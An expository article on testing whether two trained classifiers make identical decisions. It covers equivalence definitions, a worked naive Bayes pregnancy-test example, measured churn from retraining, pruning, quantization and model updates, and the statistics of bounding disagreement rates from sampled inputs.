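# Testing whether two trained classifiers behave identically and describing where they disagree

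## What it means for two classifiers to behave identically

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", mark a loan application "approve" or "decline", or assign a diagnosis to a set of test results. Engineers usually train a classifier by fitting a model's numerical parameters to past examples. Owners of most classifiers later retrain them on newer data, compress them to fit a smaller device, or replace them with a different kind of model. Each time, they need to check whether the new model will make the same decisions as the old one. Researchers call this task equivalence checking.

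Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and still behave differently. Suppose two spam filters each classify 90 of the same 100 emails correctly. If they misclassify the same ten emails, they agree on all 100, but if their errors don't overlap, they disagree on 20.

The question comes up in several branches of machine learning. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, point to knowledge distillation, in which a small neural network learns to imitate a large one, and to networks that engineers must update for security reasons. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, considered smaller changes. They asked whether rounding a model's parameters, or adding a few training examples, changes the classification of any input. If not, they asked how far the parameters can move before a classification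 changes. If so, they asked "which, and how many" inputs the two models disagree on.

The reference model is the classifier already in use or trusted, and the new model is the one meant to replace it.

### From probabilities to decisions

Many classifiers, such as Bayesian networks, compute a probability before making a decision. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing the dependencies between them and a table of probabilities for each variable. Given the observed features of a case, such as test results, the network computes the probability of the class of interest. A user who needs a yes or no then compares that probability with a threshold.

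Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, call the outcome of this comparison, taken over all inputs, the classifier's decision function. For an input x, a class c and a threshold T,

f(x) = 1 if Pr(c | x) ≥ T, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

The threshold is part of the classifier, so two copies of one network with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 output the same probabilities but have different decision functions. With more than two classes there is usually no threshold, and the model outputs the class with the highest probability or score. Because a function must return one class, the classifier also needs a rule for ties. Eleftheriadis and colleagues choose the tied class with the lower index.

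The decision function leaves out how a model reaches its answer, and it can be much simpler than the model. *Explaining Classifiers* (Shih, 2019) gives a Bayesian network with four yes/no features, two hidden variables and seven probability tables. The network's decisions on all 16 inputs follow a single rule, which gives 1 exactly when feature F and at least one of the other three features are present. Later work in this line still starts from the decision function. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) represents a classifier with any number of classes by one logical formula per class, which is true on exactly the inputs that the classifier puts in that class.

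### Equal parameters, equal outputs, equal decisions

Two classifiers can be "the same model" in several senses, some stricter than others. In the strictest sense, all their parameters are equal. This guarantees that they behave identically, but classifiers with different parameters can also behave identically. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer of a neural network, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but not what the network computes.

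Two classifiers have equal outputs if they produce the same numbers on every input, regardless of their parameters. Eleftheriadis and colleagues call this strict equivalence and note that it is often too strong a requirement. Retraining almost always changes the probabilities slightly.

A looser definition of identical behavior allows a tolerance. Two models are ε-equivalent if their numerical outputs differ by less than ε on every input. When a model has several outputs, the definition must also specify how to measure the distance between two lists of numbers. Eleftheriadis and colleagues use an example in which one network outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and another outputs (0.25, 0.6, 0.15). The largest absolute difference is 0.1 and the sum of the absolute differences is 0.2, so with ε = 0.15 these outputs are within the tolerance only by the first measure.

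However, both of those networks choose the second class. Decision equivalence requires only that the two models output the same class on every input. The neural network literature calls it top-1 or argmax equivalence. Top-k equivalence is stricter and requires the k highest-ranked classes to match in order, which matters for a system that shows users a ranked list.

Even when ε is small, neither ε-equivalence nor decision equivalence implies the other. Suppose the decision threshold is 0.5. If the reference model outputs 0.501 on some input and the new model outputs 0.499, the outputs differ by only 0.002, but the decisions are opposite. If the outputs are instead 0.51 and 0.99, they differ by 0.48, but the decisions are the same.

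Whether ε-equivalence implies decision equivalence depends on the margin, the distance between an output and the point at which the decision changes. If every probability from the reference model is at least ε away from the threshold, ε-equivalence implies decision equivalence, because no output can move far enough to cross the threshold. With several classes, the top class must lead the runner-up by at least 2ε, since one score can fall by ε while the other rises by ε. Real models seldom keep such a margin on every input. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires the new model to match the reference model's class only where the reference model's confidence is at least δ.

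Another difference is that decision equivalence carries over from one version to the next, while agreement within a tolerance does not. If version 2 makes the same decisions as version 1, and version 3 makes the same decisions as version 2, then version 3 makes the same decisions as version 1. But if the three versions output 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 on the same input, each update stays within a tolerance of 0.05, yet the third version differs from the first by 0.08. If a team checks each release only against the previous one, its model can change a lot over several releases without failing a check.

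### The disagreement region and the input domain

If two models are not decision equivalent, their decisions differ on at least one input. Any such input is a counterexample to equivalence, and the set of all of them is the disagreement region. When an update replaces one model with the other, each input in the region is a flip, meaning that its decision changes.

The size of the region has two natural measures. One is the share of possible inputs that fall inside it, counting every input equally. The other is the disagreement rate, the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution falls inside it. A region that covers half of all possible inputs may have a disagreement rate near zero if those inputs rarely occur, and a region containing only one input can have a high rate if that input is common.

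Choi and Van den Broeck (2018), in *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, use expected classification agreement, which is one minus the disagreement rate. Some features are expensive to collect, so they search for the subset of features and the new threshold that together maximize agreement with the original classifier within a budget.

Counting inputs is simple when every feature has a few possible values. A numeric feature such as age has infinitely many, though a model may treat most of them alike. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes a decision tree (a chain of yes/no questions) that distinguishes only three ranges of age and four of body mass index, so twelve combinations cover every patient. A neural network generally has no such short list, and the natural counterpart of a count is the volume of the region where the two classifiers disagree.

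Both measures depend on which inputs count as possible, and a claim that two models are equivalent is incomplete unless it specifies those inputs. Teuber and colleagues define equivalence with respect to a stated input set, and Eleftheriadis and colleagues place a lower and an upper bound on each feature. A classifier for photographs of handwritten digits accepts any grid of pixel values, and nearly all such grids look like static. If two digit classifiers disagree only on static, a proof of equivalence over all pixel grids would fail because of differences that no user cares about. A very small domain, such as the close surroundings of one training image, makes a proof easier to obtain but gives little information about other inputs.

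### A worked example with three pregnancy tests

Chan and Darwiche illustrate their method with a classifier small enough to work through by hand, and Shih and colleagues and Darwiche later reuse it. It takes the results of three tests, a urine test, a blood test and a scan, and answers "yes" if the probability of pregnancy is at least 0.9. Before any test, the probability is 0.87; this starting value is the prior. The tests make errors at these rates:

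| Test | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Urine | 0.27 | 0.107 |
| Blood | 0.36 | 0.106 |
| Scan | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The model is a naive Bayes classifier, the simplest kind of Bayesian network classifier. It assumes that once we know whether the patient is pregnant, the result of one test carries no further information about the results of the others. Under this assumption the evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes log(p/(1−p)), with natural logarithms. Each result contributes a fixed weight, the logarithm of how much more likely that result is in a pregnant patient than in one who is not pregnant:

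log-odds after the tests = log-odds of the prior + sum of the weights of the results.

A positive urine test has weight log(0.73/0.107) = 1.92, and a negative one has weight log(0.27/0.893) = −1.20. The corresponding weights are 1.80 and −0.91 for the blood test, and 4.50 and −2.29 for the scan, which is by far the most reliable of the three. The prior contributes log(0.87/0.13) = 1.90, and the threshold of 0.9 becomes 2.20.

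For a patient with positive urine and blood tests and a negative scan, the sum is 1.90 + 1.92 + 1.80 − 2.29 = 3.33, which corresponds to a probability of 0.965. The sum is above 2.20, so the decision is "yes".

Three tests with two possible results each give eight possible inputs. The table lists each input and the share of patients who would have it under the reference model. The last two columns are for a new model with a prior of 0.60.

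| Urine | Blood | Scan | Share of patients (prior 0.87) | Probability (prior 0.87) | Decision | Probability (prior 0.60) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 36.6% | above 0.999 | yes | above 0.999 | yes |
| + | + | − | 4.2% | 0.965 | yes | 0.862 | **no** |
| + | − | + | 20.6% | 0.999 | yes | 0.997 | yes |
| + | − | − | 3.5% | 0.650 | no | 0.294 | no |
| − | + | + | 13.5% | 0.999 | yes | 0.996 | yes |
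| − | + | − | 2.7% | 0.552 | no | 0.217 | no |
| − | − | + | 7.7% | 0.987 | yes | 0.943 | yes |
| − | − | − | 11.1% | 0.076 | no | 0.018 | no |

The reference model outputs "yes" exactly when the scan is positive or the urine and blood tests are both positive.

Changing the prior adds the same amount to the log-odds of every row, so only the rows nearest the threshold determine how far the prior can move before this rule changes. Chan and Darwiche find that the lowest log-odds among the "yes" inputs is 3.327 (urine and blood positive, scan negative) and the highest among the "no" inputs is 0.619 (only urine positive). With the threshold at 2.197, every row can fall by up to 1.130, or rise by anything less than 1.578, without changing a decision. The prior can therefore lie anywhere from 0.684 up to, but not including, 0.970. The models in that range have different parameters and give different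 probabilities, but they are all decision equivalent.

Chan and Darwiche also improve the urine test, cutting its false-negative rate from 0.27 to 0.10 and its false-positive rate from 0.107 to 0.05. For a patient with only a positive blood test, the probability of pregnancy drops from 0.55 to 0.30, but the decision stays the same on all eight inputs.

Now suppose a hospital retrains the model on records from a different group of patients, 60% of whom are pregnant, and the tests' error rates stay the same. The new prior of 0.60 lies outside the safe range. The log-odds in every row fall by 1.50, and the patient with positive urine and blood tests and a negative scan drops from 3.33 to 1.83, below the threshold. The other seven decisions do not change. The model now answers "yes" if and only if the scan is positive, so the urine and blood tests no longer affect the outcome.

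The answer flipped on an input whose probability fell by about 0.10. For a patient with only a positive urine test, the probability fell by 0.36, from 0.650 to 0.294, but the answer was "no" both times. Someone looking for disagreements by sorting the inputs by change in probability would therefore not have checked the flipped input first.

The disagreement region here is a single input, which is one eighth of the possible inputs, or 12.5%. The disagreement rate is much lower. Under the reference model's distribution, the flipped input accounts for

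0.87 × 0.73 × 0.64 × 0.10 + 0.13 × 0.107 × 0.106 × 0.99 = 0.042,

or about 4.2% of patients. Under the new model's distribution, with 0.60 and 0.40 in place of 0.87 and 0.13, it accounts for about 3.3%. Neither figure is more correct than the other, since they describe different groups of patients. As long as the error rates of the tests hold, the rate must lie between 1.1% (nobody is pregnant) and 4.7% (everybody is). And on the domain of patients whose urine test came back negative, the two models are decision equivalent.

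A third model keeps the original prior of 0.87 but drops the urine and blood tests. It outputs 0.998 after a positive scan and 0.40 after a negative one, so it also answers "yes" exactly when the scan is positive. On the flipped input it gives a probability of 0.40, while the retrained model gives 0.86. The two models are decision equivalent even though they have different priors and features. A hospital using the retrained model could therefore switch to the third and stop ordering the urine and blood tests without changing any answers.

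### Why a proof of equivalence can be hard to find

With eight possible inputs, checking equivalence means reading down a table. The table doubles in length with every yes/no feature, so 30 of them give about a billion rows. Features with more than two values make it grow faster. One real dataset that Chan and Darwiche use describes mushrooms by 22 features, which allow about 10^14 different inputs. A computer that compared two models on a million inputs per second would need about three years to check them all. A neural network with real-valued inputs has no finite table.

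Researchers therefore build verifiers, programs that reason about many inputs at once. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false equivalence, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Declaring two models equivalent because they agree on a thousand test inputs is unsound, because the next input might be a counterexample.

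Practical tools often give up completeness for speed. Teuber and colleagues, for instance, compute a range that is certain to contain the true difference between two networks. If the whole range lies within the tolerance, the networks are ε-equivalent. If it does not, the networks may differ by more than the tolerance or the range may be too wide, so the tool has to divide the domain into smaller parts and try again.

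The difficulty comes partly from imperfect tools and partly from an asymmetry between refuting equivalence and proving it. A single counterexample refutes equivalence, and anyone can check it by running both models on that input and comparing their answers. A proof has to rule out disagreement on every input in the domain, and there may be no short piece of evidence that does so.

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much computation they require. NP is the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Is there an input on which these two models disagree?" is in NP, because such an input is the evidence. In coNP, a "no" answer has such evidence, so "Are these two models equivalent?" is in coNP. A problem is coNP-complete if it is in coNP and at least as hard as every other problem there, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method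 for all of them. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Every known algorithm has cases in which its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

Teuber and colleagues proved that decision equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network whose units pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Earlier work had proved the same for ε-equivalence, so comparing only the final classes does not make the problem easier in the worst case. Shih and colleagues showed that even for a simple model, naive Bayes, converting the classifier into a decision diagram is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. A decision diagram is a kind of flowchart that makes later comparisons quick.

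These worst-case results imply that no method is fast on every pair of models, unless the common belief is wrong. They don't establish how long it takes to compare any particular pair.

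## How often decisions change when a model is updated

Before replacing a model, a team usually measures the accuracy of both versions on the same test cases. Similar accuracy limits how often their decisions can differ, but the limit is loose. Whenever two classifiers give different answers to the same input, at least one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree on more inputs than they get wrong between them. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

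|e₁ − e₂| ≤ disagreement rate ≤ e₁ + e₂.

Two models with 95% accuracy can disagree on at most 10% of inputs. With only two classes, the exact disagreement rate is e₁ + e₂ − 2b, where e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates and b is the share of inputs that both get wrong. If their errors were independent, b would be 0.25% and the models would disagree on 9.5% of inputs. Finding the actual b requires comparing the two models case by case, because b can't be calculated from the accuracy figures.

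A negative flip is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, and a positive flip is the reverse. With more than two classes, a wrong answer can also become a different wrong answer. The change in accuracy equals the rate of positive flips minus the rate of negative flips.

Researchers have studied this problem under several names. In 2016 Milani Fard and colleagues called the disagreement between two versions of a classifier prediction churn. In 2020 Marx and colleagues measured predictive multiplicity, or conflicting predictions from models that are about equally accurate. The set of such models is known as the Rashomon set, which *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines as all models whose error rate exceeds a reference model's by at most a fixed tolerance. A replacement model often comes from this set, so *Predictive Churn with the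 Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) used the disagreement within it to estimate how much churn an update will cause. The estimate need not take much computation. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a few models with varied training data and parameters gave nearly the same result as about two million models.

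### Retraining on new data or with a new seed

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured churn on nine chemistry datasets, each with a yes/no question about a molecule or material. For each dataset, they trained ten small neural networks on different bootstrap samples, which imitate a fresh collection of data by repeating some training examples and leaving out about 37%. They then compared all 45 pairs of networks on the same test cases. Depending on the dataset, the accuracy of two networks differed on average by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but their decisions differed on 8.0% to 21.8% of cases.

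On BACE, one of the datasets, the networks were 77.9% accurate, so the upper bound on disagreement between two of them was 44% of molecules. Independent errors would have given 34%. The measured rate was 16.1%, or about one changed decision in six. This means that both networks in a typical pair misclassified about 14% of the molecules, so most of their errors were shared.

More training data reduced churn only slightly. On BACE, churn was 18.2% with 200 training molecules, 14.9% with 800, and 16.1% with all 968. The largest of the nine datasets, with 4,658 training examples, had 15.2% churn. On the three most imbalanced datasets, churn was two to four times as high for the rarer class as for the common one. A bootstrap sample changes the training data fairly drastically, so a team that adds one month of records to several years' worth may see less churn.

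Retraining a model on the same data can change its decisions. Training starts from random parameter values and processes the examples in a random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of several standard tasks. Pairs of runs disagreed on about 2% of test items in the most stable task and 32% in the least stable one. Some of the disagreement in the least stable task was unavoidable because accuracy varied a lot between runs. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, accuracy stayed close to 85%, but pairs of runs still disagreed on 5.2% of the answers. According to *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021), differences in data preprocessing and hardware can also change a model's decisions.

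### Pruning

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing parameters or whole layers. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, applied eight pruning methods to two kinds of language model. They trained each configuration with 30 different random seeds and compared the majority decision of the 30 pruned models with that of 30 unpruned ones. Majority voting removes much of the randomness from the seed, so the remaining differences are mostly due to pruning.

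For BERT, a widely used language model, pruning (removing) 20% of the parameters changed 3% to 10% of decisions about whether a film review was positive. Pruning half of them changed 9% to 13%. In a three-class task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, pruning half the parameters changed 5% to 26% of decisions, depending on the pruning method. The texts whose classification changed were longer and harder to read than average, and both the pruned and the unpruned models were less accurate on them.

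The flip rate also depends on where the test inputs come from. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, deleted six layers from Laya, a model that reads a text and a question and picks one of several named options. This changed 0.9% of its decisions on 1,221 items resembling its training data and 9.1% on 800 questions from public benchmarks. Laya does little better than guessing on the public questions, so many of its original answers there probably scored only slightly above the alternatives. Even so, testing only on familiar data would have underestimated the flip rate on the public questions by a factor of about ten.

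### Quantization

Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits (for example, 4 instead of 16), is the most thoroughly measured of these changes, largely because of *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). In that paper, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They left out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised their multiple-choice figures by a further 20% to 40%.

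The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a random change to a multiple-choice answer is more likely to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin between the two most probable options, which tends to be wide when a model is right and narrow when it is wrong. In one 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2, 5.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. The wrong answers that changed also became correct slightly more often than chance would predict.

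Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, counted every kind of flip. They put 31,275 public questions to Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that chooses from a fixed list of options, and to four quantized versions of it:

| Version | Decisions changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
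| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 264 (0.8%) | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 520 (1.7%) | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 (3.2%) | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,502 (4.8%) | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

Q4_K_M changed almost four times as many decisions as Q8_0, but accuracy alone would make it look like the most faithful copy because it lost only six right answers.

Other measurements vary widely. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) found that 4-bit quantization changed 265 of 9,000 answers about images, or 2.9%. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) tested small text classifiers and found that 8-bit quantization changed only 1 label in 192, or about 0.5%, for each family of models.

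Some of these flips aren't due to quantization. Computers round when they do arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which can flip a close decision. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted the same model with identical settings and compared its answers to 2,400 questions. Between 0 and 22 decisions changed with the serving program vLLM, depending on the model and its number format, and none changed with llama.cpp, another serving program. Switching programs without quantizing changed about 155 of the 31,275 decisions, which accounts for part of the 8-bit counts in the table.

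The effect can be much larger. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), processing the same inputs in different groups changed 0.8% to 6.4% of an 8-bit model's choices. For two of the models tested, regrouping the inputs changed more choices than switching between the 8-bit and 16-bit versions did. A deployed model may therefore not strictly have a single decision function, because its answer to an input can depend on which other inputs arrive at the same time. Measuring flips requires comparing the reference model with itself first.

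Most flips occur where the reference model is unsure. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that a smaller, 9-billion-parameter version of Clef gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions. Those questions contained all of the Q8_0 version's flips and 86% of the NVFP4 version's. However, NVFP4 changed 11 of the 18,125 answers that the original gave with at least 90% confidence. Each of these is a counterexample to δ-top-1 equivalence at δ = 0.9.

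The size of the shift in probabilities roughly predicts the flip rate. This shift can be measured by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured it on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. The share of next-word choices that changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average total variation of 0.03 would suggest that about 3% of choices change. Khan and Tiwari found a similar ratio, 0.92, when they rounded Laya's parameters, but the rule failed when they deleted layers.

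### Replacement by another model

A new version of a model usually differs from the old one in its training data and training method, and sometimes in its size. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied five such updates among small open models released between 2023 and 2025. Each model answered 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark without writing out its reasoning. Accuracy rose in four of the five updates, but in all five the new model incorrectly answered between 24.7% and 29.3% of the questions the old one had answered correctly.

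These percentages leave out the questions that the old model got wrong, so they are not disagreement rates. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the new model incorrectly answered 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old model got right. Its accuracy still rose by 2.1 points, so it must have correctly answered about 428 questions that the old model got wrong. The disagreement rate was therefore at least 26% (793 of 3,000 answers), not counting changes from one wrong answer to another.

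Answers were more stable on easier tasks. On school-level math problems, where Qwen2.5 was already right about nine times in ten, the same update made only 2.6% of the right answers wrong. The worst case was an update of the model Mistral on competition math. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points, yet the new version failed on 55% of the problems the old one had solved.

Going back to an older model can undo a larger share of correct decisions than upgrading does. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, 6.7% of the judgments that had matched a human's stopped matching after a move from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, compared with 21.8% after a move back. Developers have a financial reason to move back, since older models often become cheaper when new ones come out.

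### Who is harmed by a flip

Reversed decisions most directly harm the people they are about. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom one model rejects but an equally accurate model would have approved. The applicant can reasonably ask why the lender's choice of model should decide the outcome. Earlier research that the paper cites found that predictions vary most near the decision boundary and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

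In *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario*, updating a prostate cancer model changed the risk band of 11.6% of 709 patients, raising it for 7.1% and lowering it for 4.5%. The update also redefined the score as each patient's risk if nobody had surgery, a change that patients could not detect from the score alone.

Flips also harm users who have learned where the old model makes mistakes. Bansal and colleagues studied this problem in 2019 as backward compatibility in human-AI teams. Suppose a model errs on 10% of cases, all of one recognizable type, and a doctor has learned to overrule it on those, so that together they make no errors. A new model that errs on 6% of cases is more accurate, but if its errors fall among cases where the doctor has learned to trust the model, the pair's error rate rises from zero to 6%.

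Software that uses a model's output can have the same difficulty, even when few decisions flip. Many systems send a case to a human reviewer if the model's confidence is below a threshold. When Khan and Tiwari deleted six layers from Laya, over 99% of its decisions on familiar items stayed the same, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 5.9% to 39.2%. A review threshold tuned to the original model would have sent the wrong cases to reviewers. Rescaling the probabilities with a single fitted number reduced the gap to 3.6%.

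### Training methods that reduce flips

Not every flip is worth preventing. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) points out that positive flips, where a wrong answer becomes right, are the purpose of an update, and that changes from one wrong answer to another do little harm. Some methods therefore try to make training more repeatable in general, while others specifically try to preserve the old model's right answers.

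Averaging several models makes training more repeatable if each model is trained on a different sample of the data. Prastalo and Jablonka trained five networks on five bootstrap samples and averaged their predictions, a technique called bagging. Bagging reduced churn by 40% to 54% on every dataset with no loss of accuracy, but it takes five times as much computation. Averaging five networks trained on the same sample with different seeds had no consistent effect, because it removes only the variation caused by the seed, not the variation caused by the data.

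They also proposed a method that needs less computation, which trains two networks on different bootstrap samples and penalizes them for disagreeing. It reduced churn by a median of 65%, lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points, and used twice the computation of a single network. The penalty's strength has to suit the model. The setting that worked for small networks lowered accuracy by 26 points in a large image model, and a weaker penalty avoided the drop.

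If the seed is the main source of churn, codistillation can reduce it without requiring several models to run in deployment. Two networks learn to match each other during training, and only one of them is deployed. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) reports that codistillation reduced the average difference between the predicted probabilities of two retrained models by 35%, about as much as averaging two networks did.

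A team can try to preserve the old model's answers through distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one. Khan and Tiwari tried this after deleting 12 of Laya's layers. Distillation reduced flips from 44% to 9% on familiar items, but only from 62% to 45% on the public questions. In an upgrade, a new model that imitates the old one too closely also learns the old model's mistakes.

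In 2021, Xie and colleagues required the rate of negative flips to be zero or below a fixed limit, then relaxed this requirement into a distillation term that works with ordinary training, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). A model that meets such a limit on the examples used to measure it can still flip on others. *RAGFlip* (2026) reports that Schumann and colleagues proposed interpolating between models' parameters in 2024 to reduce negative flips while keeping the gains of the update.

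A team can also keep the old model running and send it the cases on which the new one seems likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tested this by sending 10% of inputs to the old model. In the best of three trials, an update of Google's Gemma on programming problems, this method repaired 5 of 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because some of the inputs sent to the old model were ones that only the new model got right. Sheng and Lu chose the signal for predicting failures in each trial after seeing the results, so a team that had to choose in advance might do worse.

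## What testing on sampled inputs can and cannot establish

The usual way to compare two classifiers is to run both on a sample of inputs and count how often their decisions differ. This needs no labels, because counting disagreements doesn't require knowing which answer is right. A team with a few hundred labeled cases may have millions of unlabeled ones in its logs, and it can use them all. The team needs labels only to tell negative flips from positive ones.

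### What a run of agreements shows

Suppose the disagreement rate is p and a team draws n inputs independently from the distribution that p refers to. Each draw misses the disagreement region with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If two classifiers disagree on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that they agree on all n independently sampled inputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any higher disagreement rate, at least 95% of samples of this size would contain a disagreement. After n agreements in a row, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

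With n = 10,000 the bound is 0.03%, or about one input in 3,300. A service that makes a million decisions a day could pass this test and still flip 300 of them daily. Rarer disagreements need much larger samples:

| Disagreement rate | Chance that 1,000 draws miss it | Chance that 10,000 draws miss it | Draws needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00004 | practically zero | 299 |
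| 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 29,956 |
| One in a million | 0.999 | 0.99 | about 3 million |

In the pregnancy example, where the disagreement rate is 4.2%, a sample of 50 patients has a 0.12 probability of missing the one input on which the models disagree. A sample of 70 is needed for a 95% chance of including it. Running both models on all eight possible inputs would be faster and would settle the question.

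The advantage of sampling is that the bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Ten thousand agreements give the same 0.03% bound for eight possible inputs, the 10^14 possible mushrooms, or a neural network with infinitely many inputs.

### When the sample contains disagreements

If k of the n draws are disagreements, the natural estimate of the rate is k/n. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a range around it. Its lower limit p_L is the rate at which k or more disagreements would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper limit p_U is the rate at which k or fewer would:

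Σ (i = k to n) C(n, i) p_L^i (1 − p_L)^(n−i) = 0.025

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p_U^i (1 − p_U)^(n−i) = 0.025

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. The interval is called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution instead of the bell-curve approximation, which is poor when k is small.

Two flips among 50 patients give an estimate of 4%, with an interval from 0.5% to 13.7%. Blagojevich and Sunderland's 264 flips in 31,275 questions give an interval from 0.75% to 0.95%. The precision depends mostly on the number of flips. Estimating a low rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 400 flips, however many inputs must be sampled to find them.

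With k = 0, the second equation becomes (1 − p_U)^n = 0.025, so p_U is about 3.7/n. The rule of three gives a lower figure, 3/n, because it is one-sided. The lower limit is zero anyway, so the whole 5% can go to the upper limit.

### Why McNemar's test answers a different question

Researchers who compare two classifiers on the same labeled cases often use McNemar's test. It takes the number of cases that went from right to wrong, b, and the number that went from wrong to right, c, and computes

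(b − c)² / (b + c).

If the two models are equally accurate, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a larger value is evidence that their accuracies differ.

The test can't detect losses and gains that cancel out, and it ignores changes from one wrong answer to another. For the 4-bit Q4_K_M version of Clef, with 436 losses and 430 gains, the statistic is 6²/866 = 0.04, which gives no sign of a difference in accuracy. Yet any one of that version's 1,000 changed decisions is enough to refute decision equivalence, without a significance test. The statistic for the other 4-bit version, NVFP4, is 30.9 because its losses and gains are less evenly balanced.

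### What the 3/n bound assumes

The first assumption is that the draws are independent. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one car's camera mostly show the same road in the same light, so they carry far less information than as many photographs from different journeys. Repeated records of one patient cause the same problem.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the team sampled. For the copy of Laya with six layers deleted, the exact interval on familiar items runs from 0.45% to 1.6%, far below the 9.1% Khan and Tiwari measured on public questions.

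A team can guard against some shifts by sampling each group of inputs separately. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the rates in the groups, so it can't exceed the highest of them, whatever the mix of groups. In the pregnancy example, the rate stays between 1.1% and 4.7% for any proportion of pregnant patients. This limit is no longer guaranteed if the inputs within a group change or a new kind of input appears.

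Finally, the team must not have used the test sample to build or choose the new model. Suppose it makes 20 compressed versions, each with a true disagreement rate of 0.03%, and tests them all on the same 10,000 inputs. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no disagreements. If the versions' disagreements are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one version shows none. The team can test its chosen version on a fresh sample, or use a wider bound that holds for all 20 at once, about 6/n. If the team trained the new model to match the old one on the test inputs, agreement on those inputs is weak evidence of agreement on others.

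Ordinary test sets also cover only the kinds of input that their designers thought of. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares two language models on inputs sampled from a much larger space, which contains every sequence of words that is reasonably plausible under one of the models. The method starts from random text and changes it step by step until the model assigns it a probability in a chosen range. This favors the most probable texts, so the method reweights the results to count every text in the range equally. It then compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each text, and repeats the process with texts that are plausible under the other model. The result estimates how many possible inputs the models score differently, but not how often users would encounter those inputs.

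### Rare regions and opponents

A test of 10,000 sampled inputs will almost certainly miss a disagreement region with a probability of one in a million. Whether this matters depends on how much harm a disagreement would do. A music service could ignore such a region, but a system that makes a billion safety decisions a year would receive about a thousand inputs from it.

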